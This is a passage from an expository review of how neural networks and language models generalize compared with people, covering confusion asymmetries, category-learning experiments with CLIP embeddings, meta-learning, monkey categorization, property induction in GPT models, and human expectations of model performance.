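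The simulations show what would happen if a network had such costs, but not that any real network has them. Even with 1,000 answers per category, the fitting method recovered none of the directional costs in the simulated observers with strong pulls, so the costs it infers for a real network with concentrated errors aren't reliable evidence of direction. Breadth and strength don't have this problem because they are calculated directly from the confusion matrix.

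### Can response bias explain the asymmetry?

Nosofsky (1991) argued that many asymmetries come from biases attached to single items, as in the rewritten version of Tversky's contrast model. *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence* (Johannesson, 1997) discusses this argument and compares several such models.

The second observer's errors are the more asymmetric, but response bias can explain them completely without asymmetric similarity. Suppose the similarity between dogs and each other category is 0.247, the other categories have no similarity to one another, and the bias towards "dog" is 1.73 times the bias towards any other answer. For a picture of a cat, the similarity-choice rule then gives "cat" a weight of 1 and "dog" a weight of 1.73 × 0.247, or 0.43. Dividing by the total gives 70% and 30%, as in the table. The other rows also match exactly.

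A single pair can never rule out bias, because some bias will always account for the difference between its two directions. Three categories can, because the similarity-choice rule requires the products around a loop to match in both directions. To derive this, write the chance of answering j to item i as b(j) × s(i, j) / Z(i), where Z(i) is the total for that row. Multiplying the chances around the cycle i → j → k → i gives

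b(i) × b(j) × b(k) × s(i, j) × s(j, k) × s(k, i) / [Z(i) × Z(j) × Z(k)]

Going round the other way gives the same factors, because s(i, j) equals s(j, i), so the two products must be equal whatever the biases are.

The first observer fails this test. The product is 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.00112 for cat → dog → car → cat, but 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.12 = 0.00096 for cat → car → dog → cat. If these are the observer's exact rates, no set of biases can produce them from symmetric similarities. The weaker asymmetry is therefore the one that bias can't explain, so the strength of an asymmetry alone is a poor guide to whether similarity itself is asymmetric.

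The test also applies to the rate-distortion account. If costs are symmetric, exp(−λ × cost) is a symmetric similarity and the two products are equal. They differ only if the costs add up to different totals in the two directions around the cycle. Asymmetric errors alone don't show that the costs are asymmetric. Johannesson reports that the similarity-choice rule, with its biases, described part of the data from the loudness experiment far better than a model that averaged the two directions, although no model fitted those data well.

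No one seems to have published this test for neural networks, although the data for it already exist. Sixteen categories give 560 possible sets of three, and 105 of the resulting equalities are independent. The main obstacle is that more than half of the error cells in a typical network's matrix are empty, so many of the products are zero.

Adding together matrices from different distortions would fill some cells, but it could create false violations, because the networks' favoured answers change with the distortion. It would be better to fit one set of symmetric similarities to all the distortions and let the biases vary with the distortion. If that model fitted as well as one with asymmetric similarities, the networks' one-way errors could be explained by bias.

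### Rare emotions that turn into common ones

Response bias can come from how often each category appears in training. Suppose one training video in ten shows helplessness and the rest show neutral faces. A model that always answers "neutral" will be wrong on only 10% of the training videos. On a test with equal numbers of both, the same model will be wrong half the time, and every error will be a helpless face labeled neutral.

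*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of faces, with 45 videos for each of 11 emotions. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, answered "neutral" for 190 of the 495 videos. The table shows some of its errors.

| Emotion | Videos of it called neutral | Neutral videos given its name |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | 26 | 1 |
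| Disappointment | 26 | 1 |
| Helplessness | 25 | 0 |
| Anxiety | 19 | 2 |
| Happiness | 18 | 1 |
| Disgust | 16 | 3 |
| Fear | 1 | 3 |

Agarwal and colleagues argue that models mistake rare emotions for common ones because of how often each appears in the training data. They couldn't inspect those data, so they counted how often each emotion's name appears in English books. The counts correlated at about 0.8 with how well Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized the emotions, though with only 11 emotions this estimate is imprecise.

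Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation. Happiness is one of the common emotions, yet Qwen2.5-VL called happy faces neutral 18 times and neutral faces happy once. Missing a brief smile would make a happy face look neutral, but missing a detail in a neutral face would not make it look happy. This would produce one-way errors even if every emotion were equally common in training.

The published matrix is complete enough to try the cycle test on a few sets of emotions. Every row has 45 videos, so counts can replace rates in the calculation. For disgust → neutral → sadness → disgust, the product is 16 × 4 × 2 = 128. In the other direction, it is 5 × 8 × 3 = 120. The products are nearly equal, as response bias predicts, even though the model called disgust neutral about five times as often as it called neutral disgust.

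Replacing sadness with fear gives a very different result. The product for disgust → neutral → fear → disgust is 16 × 3 × 6 = 288, against 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 in the other direction. A general bias towards "neutral" should have affected frightened faces too, but the model called only one of them neutral. These products depend on very small counts, and the fear example stands out partly because it is the most extreme of several. A proper test would need many more videos and every set of three categories.

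Agarwal and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers of each emotion. A score that penalizes both missed and false identifications of an emotion rose for every emotion except disappointment, ten of the 11. The published precision and recall imply that "neutral" answers fell from 190 to about 59, while "helplessness" answers rose from two to about 117. "Helplessness" became the model's most common answer, and it was wrong most of the time.

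## Learning a hidden rule from a few images

Learning experiments test generalization more directly than similarity ratings and confusions, which mostly concern things people already know. The experimenter picks a hidden rule, tells people the right answers for some images, and records their answers for new ones.

Wang (2026), in *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, gives the example of a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird versus fish" or "flies versus swims". Where the learner puts a penguin shows which rule they inferred. A rating of how alike a penguin and a tuna are would not settle this, because the learner might give the same rating under either rule.

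### Gifts for two dinosaurs

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) ran two such experiments with photographs from THINGS. In the category task, 91 people saw 120 photographs one at a time and decided which of two dinosaurs, Julty or Folty, would want each object as a gift. After each choice they learned whether they were right. The hidden rule was one of the 49 dimensions learned from the early odd-one-out choices. For some people, one dinosaur wanted the more metallic objects and the other wanted the rest. For others, the rule was about food or animals.

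In the reward task, 82 people saw 60 pairs of photographs and picked one from each pair. Each photograph was worth between 0 and 100 points, depending on how metallic (or food-related, or animal-related) the object was, and people saw both values after choosing. No photograph appeared twice, so people could use earlier answers only by generalizing from them.

People learned quickly. The fitted learning curve for the category task implies that a typical participant was right about three quarters of the time midway through. The researchers excluded people who scored below 50% (7 of the 98 recruited for the category task and 17 of the 99 for the reward task), so this slightly overstates how easy the rules were.

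### A simple learner on top of each network

The researchers then tried to predict people's choices from the embeddings of 86 pretrained models, including image classifiers, self-supervised networks, CLIP models and language models. The language models received the object's name in a phrase such as "a photo of a spoon".

For the category task, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a logistic regression on its embeddings. This simple learner multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Before every trial, they fitted it to the photographs the participant had already seen and the correct answers, then used it to predict the answer for the next photograph.

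Suppose a network has only two features, shininess and edibility. A spoon is at (1, 0), a banana at (0, 1) and a tin of soup at (1, 0.5). The participant has learned that the spoon goes to Julty and the banana to Folty. With a standard penalty on large weights, the learner gives shininess a weight of 0.40 and edibility a weight of −0.40. The tin's total is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, which converts to a 55% chance of belonging to Julty. After ten photographs like the spoon and ten like the banana, the weights are 1.63 and −1.63, and the chance rises to 69%. If the network encoded only shape, and placed the spoon and the banana together because both are long and thin, the learner could not tell them apart.

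For the reward task, the learner was a linear regression that predicted each photograph's points. The difference between its predictions for the two photographs then predicted the participant's choice. In both tasks, a second regression converted the learner's output into the probability of each response, allowing for differences between participants.

The score, McFadden's R², compares these probabilities with guessing. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. Suppose the model gave the options a person chose on four trials probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The negative logarithms add up to 1.76, against 2.77 for a model that always assigns 50%, so the score is 1 − 1.76/2.77, or 0.37.

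This score gives a model credit for predicting a person's mistakes. But people were usually right, so a learner that is simply good at the task will also score well. For comparison, Demircan and colleagues ran the same learner on the 49 THINGS dimensions, one of which is the rule. Sixteen of the 86 models predicted people's choices better than these dimensions in the category task, and seven did in the reward task. Twenty of those 23 results came from CLIP models.

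CLIP's embeddings therefore captured something about people's choices beyond the correct answers. Part of this advantage may arise because the THINGS dimensions describe kinds of object, whereas people and CLIP saw particular photographs. For example, a car under thick paint may not look very metallic.

### What went with a good match

All but one model predicted people's choices better than chance. The table shows how several properties of a model correlated with its score, pooled over both tasks.

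| Property of the model | Rank correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of its embeddings to the THINGS dimensions | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| How well it separates kinds of object | 0.29 |
| Number of independent directions in which its embeddings vary | −0.32 |

The correlation with size differs from Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2023 finding that larger models did not consistently agree more with people's odd-one-out choices. Demircan and colleagues suggest that learning tasks are more demanding. However, these properties overlap, since the CLIP models also had the most training images.

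To separate the effect of captions from that of more data, the researchers compared networks of the same sizes trained on the same 15 million pictures. Some learned by CLIP's method and others by SimCLR, which uses no text and learns to match altered versions of the same picture. The CLIP versions always predicted people better than the SimCLR versions, and versions trained with both methods did best. But captions add information, so the two methods still did not learn from equal data.

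In the same comparison, the SimCLR networks were closer to the THINGS dimensions than the CLIP networks and separated kinds of object better. Surprisingly, they predicted human learning worse, even though both properties went with a better match across the full set of models. So a network can be closer to human similarity overall and still be a worse predictor of what people learn from examples.

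### Human-aligned models did no better

If similarity determined generalization, models adjusted to fit human judgments should predict human learning better than the originals. Demircan and colleagues compared three sets of adjusted models with unadjusted versions that had the same design and training data. DreamSim and gLocal used human similarity judgments, and Harmonization used maps of which parts of an image people rely on.

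None of the three adjustments consistently made the learner's choices more like people's. The match improved for some gLocal and Harmonization models but not others, and it got worse with DreamSim. Both gLocal and Harmonization did make the rules easier to learn, raising the learner's accuracy on average.

The gLocal result is the most informative because gLocal had an advantage. It was fitted to the THINGS odd-one-out choices, and the hidden rules came from the same source. However, the experiment tested only a few models of each kind, so it could have missed a small average benefit.

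gLocal mainly applies a linear transformation to the features. This can help even though the learner already reweights the features for itself, because the penalty on large weights makes some rules easier to learn than others from a few examples, and a linear transformation can change which ones. The next experiment used only a linear transformation and did find gains.

### Training a network on thousands of small tasks

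In meta-learning, a model trains on many different tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) asked whether meta-learning makes a network's embeddings more human-like when the training includes no human judgments.

The researchers needed thousands of meaningful rules, so they generated them from a CLIP model with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list, in which only a few entries (here 64) are active for each picture. Many entries correspond to something a person could name, such as fabric items or small animals. Each entry defines a task where the answer is "yes" for pictures that activate the entry. After dropping entries that were active for too few pictures, they had 7,251 training tasks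 on about 118,000 photographs.

A small transformer then processed sequences of 120 photographs, about half of them "yes" cases. At each step it received a photograph's embedding and the answer for the previous photograph, and predicted the answer for the current one. The rule stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, so the transformer had to infer it from the feedback.

The embeddings passed through a learned linear layer before they reached the transformer. After training, the researchers discarded the transformer and kept the layer's output as the "meta-learned" representation. They did this for CLIP and SigLIP2 (both trained with text), DINOv3 (trained on images alone) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images). They then tested the new representations on the human data from 2024 and on two sets of odd-one-out choices.

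The table gives the estimated probability that the meta-learned version is the better fit for more people than the original is. A value near 0.5 means the data favour neither version.

| Test | CLIP | SigLIP2 | DINOv3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, THINGS objects | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Odd one out, ImageNet, more than one class | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Odd one out, ImageNet, all one class | 0.62 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
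| Category learning | >0.99 | 0.94 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Reward learning | 0.51 | 0.55 | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 |

These probabilities measure how sure we can be that there was a gain, so even a tiny gain can produce a value above 0.99 if enough people took part. Thousands did for the THINGS choices. The two learning tasks are the harder test, and on those tasks the models trained with text gained least.

The source of the tasks may explain this pattern. The 7,251 rules are built from concepts that CLIP learned with the help of captions, so the training may have improved DINOv3 and MAE by giving them some of what CLIP already had. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks inherit CLIP's biases, so "without human data" describes only the last stage of training.

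Ordinary multitask training served as a comparison to test whether exposure to the tasks was enough. It used the same pictures, rules and answers, but the model had a separate output for each rule and never had to infer which rule applied. Meta-learning matched people better than multitask training in most cases, except on odd-one-out choices within one class (for CLIP and MAE) and reward learning (for SigLIP2 and MAE). In the reward task, only DINOv3 clearly improved on both its original and multitask versions.

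The researchers also replaced the rules. Rules from an earlier layer of CLIP, which mostly concern textures, patterns and parts of objects, produced a poorer match in nearly every test. Rules based on CLIP's raw numbers, which tend to mix several concepts, also produced a poorer match, though the difference wasn't clear for CLIP and SigLIP2 in the learning tasks. But there were only 499 tasks from the earlier layer and 768 from the raw numbers, and having fewer tasks could explain some of the difference.

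### What monkeys learn without captions

Monkeys can help test the role of language because they see much as people do but have no words for what they see. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, trained three macaques on more than ten rules for sorting images into two groups, over roughly 315,000 trials. Wang reports that the monkeys learned a common category in only two or three days and could then sort pictures they had never seen, including kinds of object that had not appeared in training. They generalized the distinctions between animate and inanimate, indoor and outdoor, and large and small. When the researchers assigned pictures to two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalized poorly.

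The monkeys also failed to generalize a rule that separated Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people generalized well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved most like networks trained to match images with language. This agrees with CLIP's advantage in the dinosaur experiment and suggests that visual structure is enough for many but not all of the rules people use.

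The monkeys' failure to learn the cultural rule does not show that language is needed, however, because they also lacked people's experience of the objects. Wang asks whether monkeys with a richer upbringing would learn the rule. The web photographs used to train a network may include many such objects, so the network could resemble the monkeys for a different reason. A reviewer of the preprint by Zhang and colleagues also found it unclear whether monkeys and people apply the same rules even when both succeed. The researchers plan to check whether the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong also slow people down.

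### Three Dalmatians or three different animals

The choice of examples can matter more than their similarity to the new item. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalysed experiments by Lewis and Frank in which 520 adults learned made-up words from photographs. They saw one or three examples of a word, then picked everything else it could name from 24 pictures. The table shows how often they extended the word to distant members of the same broad category, such as a turtle when the examples were dogs. Distances are cosine distances from the examples' average DINOv2 embedding.

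| Examples of the word | Average distance to the distant members | Extended to them |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.88 | 2.6% |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.89 | 1.1% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 0.86 | 1.8% |
| Three different animals | 0.85 | 77.5% |

The experiments also used vegetables and vehicles, and the figures cover all three categories. The answers change completely between the rows, even though the distance hardly changes. The size principle predicts this, because three Dalmatians would be a strange coincidence if the word meant "animal".

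Similarity still had some effect. Within the taught category, adults extended a word less to pictures farther from the examples, whichever of the eight trained networks Vera used to measure distance. The same was true when a network with random weights measured distance, so the networks' training can't be the whole reason. When Vera allowed the effect to differ from picture to picture, it remained reliable for only five of the eight trained networks.

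A similarity-based learner can respond to the spread of the examples if it has a suitable rule. Vera tried one that accepts any picture at least as typical as the least typical example. With this rule, a supervised vision transformer and a version of DINOv2 each accepted none of the 12 distant members after three near-identical examples and 10 after three varied ones. But the DINOv2 learner also accepted 20 of 48 pairings from outside the category, while the supervised transformer accepted none. Adults chose a turtle in 431 of 600 sessions when the examples were varied animals and in one of 600 when they were vehicles. The DINOv2 learner accepted the turtle in both cases, and the supervised transformer rejected it in both. The fairest version of a similarity account would adjust the similarity gradient itself to the spread of the examples, but Vera did not test rules that do this.

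In another experiment, Vera taught a model learner words that each covered two categories, such as "tromble" for cats and dogs or "mivor" for frogs and trucks. The learner represented a word by the average of its examples' embeddings. It named new pictures correctly 85% of the time for words that joined close categories and 53% for distant ones, where guessing would give about 33%. Averaging makes this gap almost automatic, since the average of frog and truck embeddings lies between the two categories and may be near neither.

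The evidence was inconclusive on whether *human* distances predict which pairs are hard for the learner. Distances from the THINGS choices correlated at −0.10 with the learner's accuracy over 61 pairs. Distances from Roads and Love's judgments correlated at −0.41 over 32 pairs, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The experiment was probably too small to detect the expected effect. DINOv2's distances correlated at about 0.5 with the human distances and at −0.5 with the learner's accuracy. If human distances were related to accuracy only through the network's distances, they would correlate with accuracy at about 0.5 × −0.5, or −0.25. Vera calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of 0.35 or stronger with 61 pairs, and 0.48 or stronger with 32. Both results are compatible with −0.25, so they give no reason to think that human similarity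 is irrelevant to the learner.

### How far similarity can stand in for generalization

In 2024, Demircan and colleagues correlated the models' scores on the learning tasks with how well the same models agreed with people on other tests. For the THINGS odd-one-out choices, the correlation was 0.54 with the original embeddings and 0.61 after a fitted linear transformation. For part of Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings, it was 0.35. Learning scores did not correlate with agreement with people on fine-grained choices between similar pictures. Among image classifiers, they correlated negatively (−0.48) with agreement with people about which parts of a picture matter.

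Even the correlation of 0.61 is probably too high, because the hidden rules came from the odd-one-out test, which also used the same photographs. A correlation of that size is enough to tell a promising model from a poor one, but not to choose between two good models or to show that an adjustment that raises a model's similarity score also makes it generalize more like people. That inference would have been wrong for the human-aligned models.

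The rules in these experiments were also unusually favourable to similarity, because each was a single dimension that people already use to compare objects. People can learn rules that don't follow such a dimension, and similarity should predict less about those. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, a 2026 comparison of children and neural networks, found that how well the two matched depended jointly on the supervision, the feature that defined the category and the perceptual alignment of the items. This is another reason to test several kinds of rule. Testing the same human-aligned models on each kind, with both narrow and varied examples, would show where similarity can substitute for measuring people's learning directly.

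## Which facts and successes carry over in language models

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are far less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. They test it with properties that people know little about, or just "property P", so that the answer depends on how the animals are related and not on what people know about the property. The question about enzyme X132 was one such test, and language models can answer these questions in words.

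### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, proposed a formula for how strongly some facts (the premises) support a conclusion. It combines the premises' similarity to the conclusion with their coverage, which is how well they represent the smallest category that contains everything mentioned. For a conclusion about a single kind of animal, c, the formula is

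strength = α × (similarity of c to the closest premise) + (1 − α) × coverage

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the premise closest to it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. For a conclusion about the whole category, such as "all birds", the strength equals the coverage.

Suppose there are only four birds, with these invented similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Penguin |
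|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Goose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

A fact about robins has a coverage of (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. With α at 0.5, the strength of "robins, therefore sparrows" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775. The same arithmetic produces several effects that psychologists have reported in people:

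| Effect | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robin → sparrow (0.775) | robin → goose (0.575) |
| Typicality | robin → all birds (0.65) | penguin → all birds (0.45) |
| Diversity | robin and penguin → all birds (0.85) | robin and sparrow → all birds (0.675) |
| Asymmetry | robin → penguin (0.425) | penguin → robin (0.325) |
| Inclusion fallacy | robin → all birds (0.65) | robin → penguin (0.425) |

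The last effect is a fallacy because penguins are birds, so a property can't be more likely to hold for all birds than for penguins. The asymmetry can arise even when similarity is symmetric, because robins cover the category better than penguins do. The gap between the two directions is (1 − α) times the difference in coverage. This has the same form as the rewritten contrast model, which adds one number per item to a symmetric similarity.

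Adding another bird to the premises can never weaken a conclusion about birds, because the similarity to the closest premise can only rise or stay the same. Adding a rabbit can weaken the conclusion. The robin is still the premise closest to the sparrow, but the smallest category is now "animals", which a robin and a rabbit cover less well. If coverage falls from 0.65 to 0.45, the strength of the conclusion about sparrows falls from 0.775 to 0.675. This effect is called non-monotonicity. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in logic, reasoning is monotonic if a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

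### Eleven effects in people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested eleven such effects with mammals, birds and vehicles. They built 792 pairs of arguments, mostly choosing pairs for which the similarity-coverage model predicted a large difference in strength. The final data came from 110 people, who each judged which argument was stronger in 66 of the pairs. Early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged all 792 pairs.

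The table shows how many of the three domains had a statistically significant preference for the argument that theory predicts is stronger. A "specific" conclusion is about one kind of thing, and a "general" conclusion is about a whole category.

| Effect | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrower conclusion is stronger | 3 | 3 | 0 |
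| Extra premise helps, general | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Extra premise helps, specific | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity, general | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, general | 3 | 2 | 0 (1 reversed) |
| Non-monotonicity, specific | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 |

GPT-3.5's answers often depended on the order in which the two arguments appeared, so its zeros don't show that it lacked information about which animals are alike. When the same group had earlier used prompts with both orders, GPT-3.5 did show the effects of similarity, typicality and narrower conclusions.

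People in the experiment didn't show the diversity effect, although it is one of the theory's best-known predictions. Han and colleagues suspect that their wide range of animals and vehicles obscured the small differences within each pair. GPT-4 did show the effect for general conclusions about mammals and birds, so in those cases it was closer to the theory's prediction than to people's judgments. It may have learned the predicted answer from its training data, which probably included descriptions of this research.

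GPT-4 and people disagreed most clearly over non-monotonicity, where adding an example weakens an argument. People thought the argument that bees have a property because flies do was stronger than the same argument with orangutans added as a second example. GPT-4 preferred the longer argument in all three domains, often with the explanation that more examples make a conclusion stronger. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the premises. A speaker making a point about bees would have no reason to mention orangutans. The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen, and GPT-4 may not have taken this into account.

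GPT-4 failed to match people here, but it didn't necessarily reason badly. If the property belongs to a complete branch of the animal family tree, learning that orangutans have it as well as flies should make it certain that bees do, because any branch that contains both flies and orangutans also contains bees.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked 610 people to rate arguments one at a time from 0 to 100, using 1,168 arguments in all. They compared GPT-4 with the similarity-coverage formula applied to human similarity ratings. For specific conclusions, the formula predicted people's ratings better than GPT-4 did for mammals and birds, but worse for vehicles. GPT-4 did badly on some general conclusions. Its ratings were uncorrelated with people's when it was told that one kind of mammal had a property and asked about all mammals. GPT-3.5 did better on these arguments. The researchers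 suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond the facts given. A chat version of GPT-3.5 with similar training mentioned its neutrality or the difficulty of deciding in almost a quarter of its answers to general arguments.

Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the animals and vehicles were. Its ratings correlated with people's at above 0.6 in all three domains. With these ratings as input, the formula predicted people's inferences better than GPT-4's own inferences did in three of the six sets of specific arguments, and worse in two. So a model can rate similarity much as people do and still not use it as people do when it draws inferences.

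### Category membership and the word "all"

Those versions of GPT are more than three years old. Later experiments have tested newer models on narrower questions, such as whether they extend facts by similarity or by category membership. People use both. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds.

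Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs contained a category and one of its members. The rest contained a category and something outside it, which could be very similar or very different. For example, by a measure based on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, a bee is more similar to birds in general (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

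When the researchers chose the pairs using this measure, the models' answers matched category membership for 79% to 85% of them. The models were also more likely to answer yes when similarity was high, for both members and non-members. Their probability of answering yes correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with similarities from human choices, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for similarities from word embeddings.

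Part of the higher correlation probably comes from the similarity measure itself. Rodriguez and colleagues represented each category by the average of its members, which places members close to their category, so a model that used only membership would also correlate with this measure. The comparison within members and within non-members is better evidence that similarity matters. When the researchers traced the judgments to the models' internal activations, they found information about membership and similarity mixed together.

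A fact's wording affects how far people extend it. Susan Gelman and colleagues found in 2002 that adults and children as young as four extend a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less readily after "bears", and least after "some bears". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated the experiment on vision-language models. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL produced the same order, whether the prompt showed a picture of a bear or just mentioned "my bear".

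Only these two of the ten models passed the preliminary tests, and the researchers used only 100 categories that both models had identified perfectly. So the result shows that a model can follow the human pattern, but it doesn't show that most do. Several of the others failed at simpler tasks, and often denied that all the blocks on a table were red after being told that there were 20 blocks and that all 20 were red.

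In the preliminary tests, the models also tended to make mistakes with objects that people treat as similar. The researchers showed each model five pictures of an object and asked whether they contained a different object. When the other object was chosen at random, the models correctly said no to all five for 78% to 98% of the categories. When the choice favoured objects that people treat as similar to the one shown, every model did worse, and the range was 27% to 78%. Objects drawn at random from the same broad category, such as another bird for a sparrow, caused fewer errors than the similar ones.

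### Teaching a model one new fact

Those experiments presented the new fact only in the prompt, so they did not change what the models had learned. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) put the new fact into the training data instead. The tests of Shepard's law on vision models had no comparable training step.

The researchers invented eight items with made-up names and arranged them in a tree of pairs, groups of four and one group of eight. Members of each group shared made-up properties. The researchers mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary training text of partly trained language models, but never described the tree. They also gave one item an extra property and measured the probability the model assigned to the item's partner having it. For comparison, they measured the probability it assigned to the partner having extra properties that belonged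 to items outside the pair.

The models gave the partner's property a higher probability than the outsiders' properties. When the researchers removed the shared properties from training, the difference disappeared. So the models had learned from the shared properties which items belonged together, and extended the new fact accordingly. Clustering the embeddings of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, also recovered the tree perfectly after this training, but not before it.

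This counts against the strongest version of a claim in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). It argues that language models should generalize to text that looks similar rather than text with a similar meaning, and reports results in which similarity of wording predicted their behaviour better than human notions of meaning did. But the made-up names gave no clue to the groups, so similar wording can't explain why a fact about one name spread to its partner. Wording may still matter a great deal in ordinary prompts.

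Larger models extended new facts less selectively than smaller ones when both had the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize each fact separately, which leaves less pressure to learn the groups. Consistent with this, the larger models memorized the facts faster. Additional ordinary training before the new facts were introduced made the models extend them more selectively.

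When sentences in the prompt grouped the items differently from the tree, two models with a billion parameters extended the property according to the prompt instead of their training. Predicting where a fact will spread therefore requires knowing what else is in the prompt.

The experiment has no human comparison, and its tree of eight items, which has no exceptions, is much simpler than real categories. The main measure also averages over everything outside the pair, so it can't show how generalization falls off as items become less similar. But the experiment suggests why language models often extend facts as people do. They learn groups from shared properties, and people write about robins and sparrows as having many properties in common.

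### Does success carry over as people expect?

People also generalize *about* models. Someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic. Whether that trust is justified is a separate question from whether the model extends facts as people do. A pocket calculator extends no facts, but its successes are easy to predict. A model could agree with people about which facts carry over from robins to sparrows and still fail on tasks they expect it to handle.

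Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these expectations. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

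For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the answers so far to find pairs more likely to produce a change. They collected 18,972 examples.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed the typical estimate and one that didn't, the final version of BERT gave the first a higher score 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right did so 60% of the time. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 69%, so people seem to carry success and failure over to similar questions. BERT also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one.

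Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how a more capable model can be worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. People use A only for arithmetic, but after seeing B's successes they trust it with all three subjects. With ten questions on each subject, A gets 10 out of 10 and B gets 20 out of 30. B answers more questions correctly, but if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, people would be better off with A.

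The researchers used BERT's estimates of people's confidence to look for this in real models. A model's score rises when people are confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. The weight on wrong answers depends on how sure a user wants to be before relying on the model. At a threshold of 50%, right and wrong answers count equally, and at 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The researchers then divided each model's score by the highest score it could get.

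| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in them.

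The scores suggest only that GPT-4's failures were no easier to anticipate than those of much weaker models. At 99%, almost all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt about them. The scores imply that people's average confidence in wrong answers was roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a small difference for a sample of 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 were wrong on 30 questions in 100 and Alpaca on 65, people would still place about half as much total confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers (30 × 0.62 = 19, against 65 × 0.61 = 40).

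Llama 2 70B answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

A model's training can produce such patterns. To a person, counting 29 letters is nearly the same task as counting 30, but Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and only 17% when it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" is more common in written text.

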